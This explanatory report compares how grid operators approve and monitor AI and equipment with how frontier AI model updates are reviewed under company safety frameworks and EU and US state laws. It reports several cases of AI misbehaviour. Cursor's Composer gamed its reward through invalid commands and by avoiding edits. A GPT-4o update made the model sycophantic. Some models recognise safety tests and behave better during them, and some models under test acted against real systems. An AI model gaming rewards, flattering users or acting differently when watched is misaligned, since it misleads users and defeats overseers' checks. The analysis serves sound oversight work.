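In a 2024 survey, NERC asked companies to score possible uses of AI from 0 (will not use) to 5 (in production). Load forecasting, which predicts how much electricity customers will use, averaged 2.83. Writing switching orders, the step-by-step instructions for connecting and disconnecting equipment, averaged 1.08. A mistake in a switching order could put power through a line that a crew is repairing.

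The survey had only 47 respondents, who chose to take part, and companies interested in AI were probably more likely to reply. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. The averages also don't show how many companies use the software. If all 47 respondents scored load forecasting, its average could come from 26 having it in production and 20 ruling it out. The same average could come from 39 scores of 3 and eight of 2, with nobody in production.

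Other sources broadly agree, though they give no comparable scores. According to AEMO, when six grid operators from Australia, Denmark, Ireland, Great Britain, California and Texas exchanged information in September 2024, most were exploring AI for forecasting, including forecasts used to set reserves. The consultancy E Source (2026) describes progress at utilities as slow, with early uses concentrated in call centres and billing, but it was announcing a study of utilities' AI plans and so had an interest in presenting them as uncertain. Jeremy Renshaw of the Electric Power Research Institute was more upbeat in Utility Dive, describing once-sceptical executives who now use AI and drones in innovative projects.

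Utilities can also buy AI as part of ordinary equipment. CISA notes that some modern industrial controllers run small, pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads. Large language models are more common in business offices, where they sometimes work on data exported from the control network. A company could therefore describe its AI projects accurately in a survey and still overlook a model that came with a controller.

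### Forecasts that change while in use

MISO, which operates the grid across much of the central United States and in Manitoba, uses load forecasting models that update while in service, and its staff monitor the models' performance. These models predict demand but do not operate equipment.

Updates to forecasting models are easy to check because staff can compare today's forecast with customers' actual electricity use by tomorrow evening. They can also run the old and new versions side by side and score both against the same day's use. But two controllers cannot both have full control of the same power plant at once, so engineers never see exactly what the other one would have done.

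Suppose a forecast's daily errors have a standard deviation of 2 percent, and an update adds a constant bias. To detect the bias with reasonable confidence, staff need roughly

(2 × standard deviation / bias)² days

A bias of 2 percent shows up in four days, but a bias of 0.5 percent takes 64 days. A model updated weekly would go through nine more versions in that time. Running the two versions together makes a small bias much easier to detect, because the same weather affects both. If the daily difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.5 percent, the 0.5 percent bias also shows up in four days.

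Operators also have time to correct a bad forecast, whereas a bad control action has already affected the equipment by the time anyone measures the result. If demand turns out higher than predicted, dispatchers can call on reserves, and automatic controls raise output within seconds or minutes.

Forecasts can still contribute to an emergency. During Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, PJM and other grid operators underestimated demand by thousands of megawatts while many power stations were failing. Some utilities in the south-eastern United States had to cut power to customers. A large power station may need many hours to start, so staff who correct a forecast an hour ahead can be too late to prevent a shortage.

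ERCOT's tools for forecasting battery charge and large flexible loads refresh their results every hour. A fixed model also produces a new forecast when it receives new data, so the hourly refresh does not mean that the models learn every hour. ERCOT does expect to create and tune models continuously because the grid is changing, sometimes very fast.

ERCOT's main forecast is the average of seven models, which limits the effect of an error in any one of them. If an update made one model's forecast 700 megawatts too high, the average would rise by only 100 megawatts. But staff who watched only the average might miss the fault, particularly if another model's error partly cancelled it, so they would need to score each model separately.

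ERCOT also sees machine learning as a possible way to estimate how customers' equipment behaves during disturbances. Planners would put the estimates into their dynamic models, so a faulty update could distort many studies without changing any equipment on the grid. Because severe disturbances are rare, planners couldn't count on the next day's measurements to reveal the mistake.

### Models that nobody has time to maintain

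A model can get worse even if no one updates it. PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 eastern US states and the District of Columbia, saw this risk during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Insights from PJM Interconnection’s Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024), written by PJM staff, reports that weekday peak demand fell by an average of 10.4 percent between March and May 2020. A model trained on earlier years would not have learned that pattern. One retrained mainly on those months might have been wrong again when offices reopened.

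Walter and colleagues found it hard to tell when a decline in performance calls for retraining or a return to a backup system. The decline can be gradual, with no obvious moment to act. Alarms and dashboards help only if staff have time to respond to them.

PJM often lacked that time. In 2019 it formed a machine learning team of volunteers who kept their regular jobs. They built a model to forecast net interchange, the power flowing between PJM and its neighbours. The model performed exceptionally well at some of the connections between them. PJM planned to use it but had nobody to evaluate and maintain it, so PJM ended the project.

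A tool for spotting unusual bids in one of PJM's markets had a similar problem. The volunteers could not always watch the dashboards, and changes in the market's data made the charts inaccurate or broke them. Even when the tool found an unusual bid, staff had no set procedure for responding.

These cases suggest that a utility should name someone to look after each model before it buys or builds one. A grid operator that approved a change procedure would have to check that this person had time to carry it out. Smaller utilities may have a greater need for a named person, since they have fewer specialists than PJM. Even ERCOT reports that few of its staff are prepared to develop and use machine learning tools.

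PJM has been more cautious about AI that would affect customers directly. During a storm in 2022, it ordered American Electric Power to disconnect some customers to prevent cascading failures. Sixteen transmission outages had created a problem more complicated than PJM's usual tools were designed to handle. Researchers later tested a method that calculates how much demand to cut and uses machine learning to suggest which local lines to disconnect. The tests went well, but in a recent internal discussion PJM's staff concluded that an operator would still have to verify each plan before sending it out, as NERC recommends.

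### An update without a change request

Utilities have procedures for recording, testing and authorising changes to important systems. In Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, the security consultant Keirsten Brager describes three changes to AI tools that might never enter those procedures:

| What changes | Who changes it | What may stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| The model behind a recommendation | Supplier | The program installed at the utility |
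| A new feature in a product approved years ago | Supplier | The product's name and original approval |
| The data that an approved tool can use | Employee | The program and the model |

Suppose a control room has a tool that warns operators when it estimates at least a 10 percent chance that a line will overload. One evening, the model estimates 12 percent and the tool issues a warning. The supplier then replaces the model on its own server. In the same conditions, the new model estimates 8 percent, so the tool issues no warning. The utility has not installed any software or changed the threshold, and no employee has had reason to file a change request.

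Operators would have trouble noticing that an updated model gives fewer warnings, because a missing warning looks the same as a healthy grid. FirstEnergy's operators had this problem in 2003, when their alarm software failed. The new model might be more accurate on average, in which case fewer warnings would be an improvement. Operators still need to know about the change, because they learned how far to trust the warnings by using the old model.

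A utility can look for such changes itself by running a fixed set of recorded situations through the tool every day. If an update alters 2 percent of recommendations, a representative set of 200 situations has about a 98 percent chance of including at least one whose recommendation changes. If the update alters only one recommendation in 1,000, the chance falls to 18 percent. The set should include plenty of rare and dangerous situations, because a random sample would probably miss a change that affected only those.

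This test is harder with a large language model. As CISA explains, engineers usually build some randomness into these models, so the same question can produce different answers. Staff would have to ask each question several times and look for a shift in the pattern of answers.

PJM's chatbot trial illustrates the same risk in office work. Walter and colleagues describe how PJM loaded its public manuals and market rules into Microsoft's Copilot Studio and let a small group of employees search them. After several months, PJM judged the chatbot imperfect but potentially very useful. That judgment applies to the models Microsoft supplied during the trial. If Microsoft later replaced them, the chatbot might interpret a rule differently even if the manuals hadn't changed.

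Cybersecurity rules currently keep many externally hosted models out of grid control. ERCOT says NERC may need to revise definitions in its standards before grid operators can properly use cloud computing for their most sensitive systems. These restrictions make it harder for a supplier to change a control-room model remotely. But many hosted AI tools therefore run outside the systems covered by NERC's strictest change rules, even when engineers use their output to make decisions about the grid.

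Ampyx Cyber recommends that utilities first list their AI tools, recording where each one runs, what data it uses and how its output affects people's work. They can then assign an owner to each tool and decide which changes need review. Brager gives no example of a utility harmed by an unnoticed update, and Ampyx Cyber sells advice on these risks. Still, such harm could occur whenever a supplier updates its product and the customer doesn't check.

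### What agencies recommend

The simplest remedy is for the supplier to tell the utility. CISA and its partners advise owners to ask suppliers to be open about the AI in their products, to agree with them on how they may use operating data, and to keep the ability to switch AI features off.

The US government has set firmer rules for its own purchases. A 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget calls for suppliers to notify federal agencies before adding new AI features to services already under contract. It also directs agencies to prohibit suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. These rules do not bind private utilities, but a utility could copy them.

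In 2025, a group of public-sector buyers supported by the European Commission published updated model clauses for AI contracts. One version covers high-risk systems under the AI Act, and a shorter one covers other systems. Under the clauses, a supplier can use the buyer's data only to carry out the contract, unless the two sides agree otherwise. The clauses are voluntary, and buyers can adapt them.

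Rules about data matter for safety as well as confidentiality. If a supplier trains one model on data from all its customers, a change in one utility's network, or faulty or deliberately corrupted data from it, could alter the recommendations that another utility receives. But a strict ban on pooling data would give models fewer examples of rare faults to train on, because many networks together record more of them than any one utility could.

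For grid control systems, the main binding rule on purchasing is NERC's CIP-013. It requires owners of high-impact and medium-impact systems to have a plan for managing the cybersecurity risks of their suppliers. The plan must cover six subjects:

- notice of security incidents at the supplier
- cooperation in responding to those incidents
- notice when a supplier's employee should lose access
- disclosure of known vulnerabilities
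- checks that software and patches are genuine and intact
- controls on the supplier's remote access

The list does not include changes in a model's recommendations. A faulty update from the real supplier would pass the authenticity check, because it would be the file the supplier meant to send.

The CIP-013 requirement to carry out the plan also does not cover the actual terms of a contract or whether the supplier keeps to them, and owners do not have to renegotiate existing contracts. A utility can therefore comply by asking for good terms and failing to get them. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned US utilities, has published model contract language on the same six subjects, but its members can accept weaker terms.

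### What contracts contain

Most signed utility contracts are confidential, so the advice is poor evidence of what suppliers have agreed to. A large utility may be able to negotiate special terms, while a small one may have to accept the supplier's standard contract.

When a utility buys control-room software, the supplier typically demonstrates the system in a factory acceptance test, and then again on site before the utility accepts it. These tests cover the version delivered that day. For software that will keep changing, the utility would also need the right to repeat the tests before each update takes effect.

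Utilities need notice early enough to test an update before it takes effect. In the forecasting example, staff needed 64 days to detect a small bias by watching the new version alone, but four days if they could run it beside the old one. Thirty days' notice in a contract would therefore be enough only if the supplier also made both versions available. An email on the day of the update would come too late for this testing, but it would still help investigators afterwards.

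The right to refuse an update is harder to obtain when the model runs on the supplier's computers. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, for example, has let customers choose whether a model moves automatically to a new version. Customers who decline can only delay the change, because a service built on the old version stops working when Microsoft retires that version.

Suppliers have good reasons for such limits. If 100 customers each kept a different version, the supplier would have to maintain and secure all 100. An old version may also contain a vulnerability that the update fixes. A workable compromise would let the utility refuse model changes while accepting security patches, but the supplier would have to release the two separately.

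Reversing an update raises similar problems. If the model runs at the utility, staff can keep the old file and reinstall it. If the model runs elsewhere, only the supplier can restore the old version, so the contract would need to state how long the supplier must keep old versions and how quickly it must restore them.

A switch that turns off a product's AI is useful only if the product still works without the AI. A maintenance program could go back to inspections at fixed intervals. But if a forecasting service uses only machine learning, turning it off would leave the control room without a forecast, so the utility would need a second source. The utility would also have to check that later updates did not turn the AI back on or move it into a function that the switch doesn't cover.

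### New York's inquiry has not produced findings

Regulators have started to ask utilities what AI they use. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission began an inquiry into AI use by gas, water and electric utilities. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) calls it an audit. As of early December, no findings from it are known.

The commission requires each utility to report every six months, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The first report was due within 60 days, or around 16 November. Utilities must explain how they use AI and state whether each model is generative or relies on classical machine learning. National Grid, one of the state's large utilities, agreed to provide this inventory.

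Most of the uses that prompted the inquiry are only distantly related to grid control. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) mentions inspections, outage modelling and customer service. Regulators were also worried about privacy and about models generating false information. Even so, Dennis DiBari of the state's Department of Public Service described the growing use of AI in critical infrastructure as a new kind of threat.

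Connecticut may follow. In October, its attorney general, William Tong, asked the state's utility regulator for a similar review (Roman, 2026, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*). Tong and the state's consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, want utilities to report the full scope of their AI systems (Greenwich Free Press, *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe of AI*).

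An inventory would help utilities find tools they had overlooked, but a list of uses and model types would not show which models change. A load forecaster that retrains every night and one unchanged since 2023 could both be listed as classical machine learning. A model updated weekly would also go through about 26 versions between reports. To find out whether utilities notice updates, regulators could ask when each model last changed, how the utility learned of the change, and what staff tested before relying on the new version.

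## How updates to frontier AI models are reviewed

PJM's chatbot ran on models that Microsoft supplied. A utility that gets its models from a supplier can ask what changed and when, but it relies on the models' developer to review updates carefully.

### Four ways a deployed model changes

- **New version:** the developer trains the model further, or trains another one, and replaces the old one on a chosen date.
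- **Retraining from user feedback:** the developer turns people's reactions into training data, adjusts the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and repeats the process as new reactions arrive.
- **Stored memory:** the weights stay the same, but software saves notes about a user and supplies them to the model in later conversations.
- **New instructions or tools:** the developer edits the system prompt, a text that the model receives before each conversation, or connects the model to more programs.

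Memory changes continuously during ordinary use, and differently for each user. A developer can edit a system prompt within hours. New model versions are less frequent. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly the first year after launch.

Retraining from user feedback can be much faster. Cursor makes an AI code editor, and Composer is its coding model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (reinforcement learning), by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' work with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and tests the result. If the tests show no significant loss of performance, Cursor releases the new version.

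At that pace, Composer could go through about 1,750 versions a year. Cursor updates the model this often because training is more reliable when the data come from the version being trained. The cycle is even shorter for Tab, Cursor's model that suggests edits as people type. Releasing a version and collecting data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

This is still periodic retraining and not online learning, but the tests have to fit into a few hours, along with everything else.

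Cursor described the method in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science, and there is no sign that Cursor has stopped using it. Nothing comparable is publicly known about the main models of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Composer is a specialised model, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 did better in a comparison of coding agents than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did at their lower reasoning settings.

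The gains from feedback were modest. In a trial with Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in people's code rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent. Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the number of edits was falling, and changed the reward.

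Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in real use than in a simulator, because people who need working code will object. They acknowledge that this depends on the reward capturing what users want. User objections are a weaker safeguard when users like something that is bad for them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o in ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The account below is OpenAI's own.

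The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, the new version generally did well in the company's offline tests, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and people in a small user trial seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy.

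Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, though nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in these sessions. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the good test results, and it released the update because the trial users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor check on this update because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of ratings the new reward used. If people rewarded flattery during training, they would probably reward it in the trial too. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

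The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched the results over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Staff edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Some users therefore had the faulty version for up to five days.

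OpenAI then promised several changes to its process:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release even if they are hard to measure and the user trial looks good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the effect to be small.

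These changes are sensible, but they came from a company's review of its own mistake, and the same company decides whether it is keeping its promises.

### When the EU code requires a new assessment

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from high-risk uses such as electricity control. The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a developer does to its model after the first large training run begins as part of the same model's life. Retraining by the same developer therefore never creates a new model, however much the model changes. The developer has to keep assessing the risks for as long as the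 model is on the market.

Companies that modify someone else's model face a different test. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, says such a company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. This test may matter for Cursor, which, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, built Composer on an open-source model.

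A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to comply with the Act. Under the code, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer makes a full risk assessment before a model first goes on the market. It has to make another in either of these situations:

- It has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. Examples are a serious incident, or a material change in the model's abilities or tendencies through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer.
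- The model is among the company's most capable on the market, and six months have passed since the last report. The company can skip this report if the model's abilities and tendencies have not changed, if a more capable model will follow within a month, or if the model is no riskier than one already assessed.

If the developer itself makes a change that meets the "material" test, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as a process to follow before a "significant update". Neither "material" nor "significant" has a numerical threshold. Between full assessments, developers run lighter tests at points they choose, such as after a set time or amount of training.

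The developer assesses the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. It must involve independent evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or a proper search finds nobody qualified. The developer must send the EU's AI Office an updated report within five business days of its final sign-off. The update does not need the office's approval, though the Commission can later demand that the developer restrict or withdraw the model.

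### California and New York leave the threshold to developers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. National Law Review lists this requirement among those already in effect.

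The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide when a modification is substantial. Smaller developers of frontier models must also provide a report after a substantial modification, but don't have to publish a framework.

Large developers must summarise in the transparency report any assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outsiders took part. They can report that no outsiders did, if that is true. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of the risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set, but no state official has to approve an update.

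New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold and the same undefined phrase. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also lets a new state office add reporting requirements, and the office might use that power to ask for more detail about updates.

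Large developers therefore write their own thresholds, but in New York, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### The companies' own triggers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks before these laws existed, and some early versions gave exact figures. They often used "effective compute", which combines the computing power spent on training with improvements in training methods. The companies revise these documents often, so the dates matter:

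| Company | Earlier trigger for new tests | Later approach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Every doubling of effective compute (December 2023) | Incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability, among other cases (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Every sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress (May 2024) | Later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance (September 2025) |
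| Anthropic | A fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements (May 2025) | Regular risk reports, every three to six months (February 2026) |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved from numerical thresholds towards judgment in deciding when to review an updated model. There was some reason for this, since a small amount of training can add a dangerous skill and a large amount may add none. But an outsider can more easily check whether effective compute has doubled or three months have passed than whether a gain was "meaningful".

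Outside evaluators sometimes test these companies' models, but company leaders make the final decision under all three frameworks.

### A model retrained every day for a year

Suppose a company retrains one of its most capable models every night. At first the model completes 10 percent of the tasks in a test of hacking skill, and each retraining adds 0.1 percentage points. After a year it completes 46.5 percent.

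If the test has 500 tasks, chance alone typically moves the score by more than a point, so comparing each version with the previous night's would reveal nothing. Comparing it with the original would reveal the change after about six weeks, when the gap reaches 4 points. The outcome under each rule depends largely on which comparison the company makes:

| Rule | What should catch the total change | How it could go unnoticed |
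|---|---|---|
| EU code | The six-monthly assessment, with the score at about 28 percent, if earlier tests have not caught it | The company releases better models, so this one is no longer among its most capable |
| SB 53 | The company's own test for a "substantially modified" version | The test compares each version only with the one before |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same test | The same weakness, unless the state adds a stricter rule |
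| Anthropic, May 2025 | The six-month limit, counted from the last full assessment | The change happens within six months and raises effective compute less than fourfold |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | A risk report within three to six months | The report relies on tests of an older version |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tests against a fixed level of dangerous capability | No single update looks large enough to prompt those tests |
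| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A comparison with the last assessed version | The company compares each version only with the one before |

Calendar deadlines work well here because nobody has to notice a change first. New York's law requires large developers to renew a disclosure statement at least every two years, but that deadline would not help because the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, not what the model can do.

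The EU code also makes it hard for a developer to avoid scrutiny by comparing each nightly update with the previous night's version. A developer can skip outside evaluators and some reporting if its model is "similarly safe" to a reference model. To meet that standard, the model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must foresee no materially greater risk. The reference model must have completed the full assessment, unless it was on the market before the code's publication in July 2025. A nightly version that had skipped parts of the assessment would not seem to qualify.

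The code also fits nightly retraining badly because the company would have to complete a full assessment before releasing any nightly change that counted as material. Under the code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, which is about 28 nights of retraining. The company could keep releasing nightly versions only while it judged every change immaterial, which gives it a reason to keep making that judgment.

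Thresholds based on computing power count a model's cumulative training, so small updates add up. Suppose a model starts at 90 percent of the EU or Californian threshold and each night's training adds 0.05 percent of the threshold. The model would reach the threshold after 200 nights. In the EU, its developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model would cross it. In California, the model would become a frontier model, and its developer would probably have to produce a transparency report. Further training triggers no such check for a model that starts above the threshold, as the most capable models are likely to do.

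The EU's one-third test is less clear when another company does the retraining. If each night's retraining took 0.1 percent of the computing power used to train the original model, the total would pass one third on day 334 if regulators counted all the nights as one modification. If they counted each night separately, every update would fall far below the threshold.

All these rules would be less likely to catch a change in the model's manner. Suppose the nightly retraining made the model slightly more flattering, but no better at hacking. The California and New York laws define a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack. Flattery would rarely meet that definition. The EU code covers "harmful manipulation", but defines this as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour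 among large populations or important decision-makers. A developer could reasonably conclude that an overly agreeable chatbot falls outside that definition.

The developer's own monitoring would then be the main protection. OpenAI's new tests for sycophancy could catch the drift if they compared each version with a fixed standard, but probably not if they only compared it with the previous night's version. Flattery is also harder to count than Composer's missing edits.

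## Which grid approval criteria carry over to frontier AI

AI developers mostly judge their own updates, whereas a grid operator judges plants that other companies have built. The operator wants a model that predicts how the plant will behave, limits that hold whatever the controller does, a tested fallback, a defined trigger for reassessment, monitoring after approval, and a named party who is responsible for failures. Each criterion works on a grid because of some feature of power equipment or the power industry that frontier AI doesn't always share.

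### Who has compared grids with AI

In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument for learning from grids. They study AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks by themselves, in supply chains, transport, hospitals and power systems. They argue that an agent needs more explicit constraints as it gains more freedom to act, and that grid operators already work on this principle. They conclude that on a grid "monitoring and fallback are part of design", since operators plan for the loss of major lines and for extreme weather, and install alarms and protection beforehand.

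For an AI agent in a control room, this would mean running its recommendations through the grid's usual security checks and deciding in advance how to respond when something goes wrong. The response could range from dispatching power plants more cautiously to cutting off some customers in a controlled way. The paper is conceptual and reports no trial of such an arrangement. It deals with agents that do particular jobs, so applying its argument to the approval of a general-purpose model is an inference.

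Other comparisons concern the grid's institutions. Christopher Covino's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI*, written for CEPA while California was debating the AI safety bill SB 1047, proposes that AI developers set and enforce standards under government supervision, as NERC does under FERC. Google has since proposed a body modelled on NERC and FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, according to New Project Media's *Google white paper outlines regulatory path for AI energy infrastructure*.

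| Grid criterion | Nearest equivalent for a frontier AI model | Who draws the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A model that predicts behaviour | Simulated use, checked against real use | No known source; an inference |
| Limits enforced from outside | Caps on spending, permissions and access | Dai and colleagues, for AI agents |
| A tested fallback | A simpler program, a person or an earlier version | Dai and colleagues, for AI agents |
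| A trigger for reassessment | A set difference from the last fully assessed version, or any new permission | No known source; an inference |
| Monitoring after approval | Counts of an agent's actions, and other models that review its work | Dai and colleagues, for AI agents |
| A named party | A registered developer under a supervised standards body | CEPA and Google |

### Predicting what a model will do

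Planners can use a dynamic model because a solar plant's response depends mainly on a few quantities, such as voltage, frequency and available sunlight. If a plant rides through voltage dips of 10 and 30 percent, and its controls have no threshold in between, planners can expect it to ride through a 20 percent dip. They can also compare the simulation with recordings of real events. The method fails when the controls contain a threshold that nobody modelled, as happened at Odessa.

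AI developers have one advantage over grid planners because they can run an exact copy of the model as often as they like, instead of relying on an approximate description of it. But no known equation predicts how a frontier model's behaviour changes between slightly different requests, so good behaviour in two cases is weak evidence about a third that seems to lie between them. Developers also can't reproduce all the people, programs and documents that the model will encounter in use.

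For frontier AI, the nearest equivalent to the dynamic models used in grid approval is a simulation of how people will use the system. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists "deployment simulation" among the company's methods, along with fixed tests, monitoring and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The developer would have to validate such a simulation against real use for it to serve the same purpose as a dynamic model.

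In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents at OpenAI responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in real use. All six models they studied made the right decision less often in the tests than in comparable situations in real use.

In grid terms, the tests were pessimistic. Pessimistic errors are safer than optimistic ones, but they might still lead a developer to hold back a good model or spend months correcting a fault that barely occurs outside the laboratory. A developer also could not apply the same correction to every model, because the error varied in size and was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring. Tests of the next model could err in the optimistic direction instead.

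### Models that recognise a test

An inverter responds to the voltage at its terminals. If a laboratory amplifier accurately reproduces the voltage of a real fault, the inverter behaves as it would in the field, because nothing in its controls distinguishes the two. Engineers could deliberately build a machine that distinguishes a test from real use, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. The deception came to light after researchers measured the cars' exhaust on the road.

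Frontier models recognise tests without anyone programming them to. Hsu and Arnesen note that models often state that a task looks like an evaluation, guess what it is testing and occasionally change their behaviour in response.

A model can suspect a test and still behave as it would otherwise, so suspicion alone does not make the results wrong. The question is how much the suspicion changes, and the evidence on that is mixed:

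- **Being told that it is a test.** Hsu and Arnesen found that telling models they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them what the test measured made a large one. The correct objective moved their success rates substantially in one direction, and an incorrect objective moved them in the other.
- **Being told that behaviour is under study.** In peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a single added line described the task as part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then took a forbidden shortcut in 7 percent of attempts, down from 34 percent. The earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57 to 53 percent.
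- **Internal signs of suspicion.** Anthropic examined the internal workings of another model, Claude Mythos 5.2, during its audits. In 43 percent of transcripts, it found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

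The first two results may not conflict, because the line peralice added also hinted at what the test was measuring. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Even so, a drop from 34 to 7 percent would be enough to turn a failed safety test into a pass.

Suppose a model completes 1,000 test tasks without a failure. If it behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, the tester can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 0.3 percent. In a worst case, the model suspects a test in 960 of the tasks and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 40 tasks are then informative, and with the same confidence the tester can rule out only failure rates above about 7 percent. The truth probably lies between these two cases, but the tester doesn't know where.

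Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists, among the limitations of its safety case, the possibility that its models are aware of being tested more often than the company believes. Grid engineers don't need to list this limitation for their controllers. The Volkswagen case suggests that AI developers could partly address the problem by relying less on laboratory tests and comparing test results with behaviour in use, as OpenAI has begun to do.

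### Limits on spending, permissions and access

Approved limits carry over best, because a limit can work without anyone understanding the model behind it. Suppose a company gives an AI agent a payment card with a limit of 500 dollars a day. The bank refuses any payment over the limit, whether the agent misread its instructions, was tricked by a fraudulent web page or learned something odd in its latest retraining. The company can similarly restrict which files the agent opens, which programs it runs and which websites it reaches.

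Dai and colleagues recommend limits of this sort for agents that manage supplies. Simulated groups of AI agents can run a supply chain, but they need budget caps or similar bounds to stop panic ordering, in which each company over-orders because the others do. These bounds have to be enforced outside the language model, because the model may not follow an instruction in its prompt.

A company would need a cap on all its agents together as well as a cap on each one. If 1,000 copies of the agent each have a card with a 500-dollar limit and all make the same mistake, they can lose 500,000 dollars in a day. Grids have the same problem, since 100,000 home batteries could each respect an export limit and still swing the supply by acting in unison.

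Someone also has to check that the limits hold. In recent incidents, models under test acted against real people or systems outside the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines one of these incidents.

The main objection is that many harms have no physical quantity to limit. Engineers with good voltmeters will agree that a voltage is 1.06 times nominal, but people who read the same conversation may disagree about whether the model was encouraging the user or manipulating them. Dai and colleagues distinguish "structural" constraints, such as the capacity of a line or the stock in a warehouse, from "semantic" ones, which concern the content of a model's output. Grid limits are structural, while most rules about what a chatbot may tell people are semantic.

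A developer can train a second model to score conversations for manipulation and block those above a threshold. This resembles a grid safety filter, except that the measure *h* comes from the second model's judgment instead of a sensor and an agreed formula. If that model misjudges a kind of conversation, the filter will be wrong every time that kind comes up.

Limits on access also do little for a model that advises people, though they suit agents that act on computers, accounts and machines. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o did its harm through ordinary conversation, and a chatbot has to be allowed to converse. A cap on spending or a list of forbidden programs would have made no difference.

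### What to fall back on

A grid fallback works when it is simple, immediately available and good enough to keep the equipment safe. The ordinary schedule on the Pacific DC Intertie is an example.

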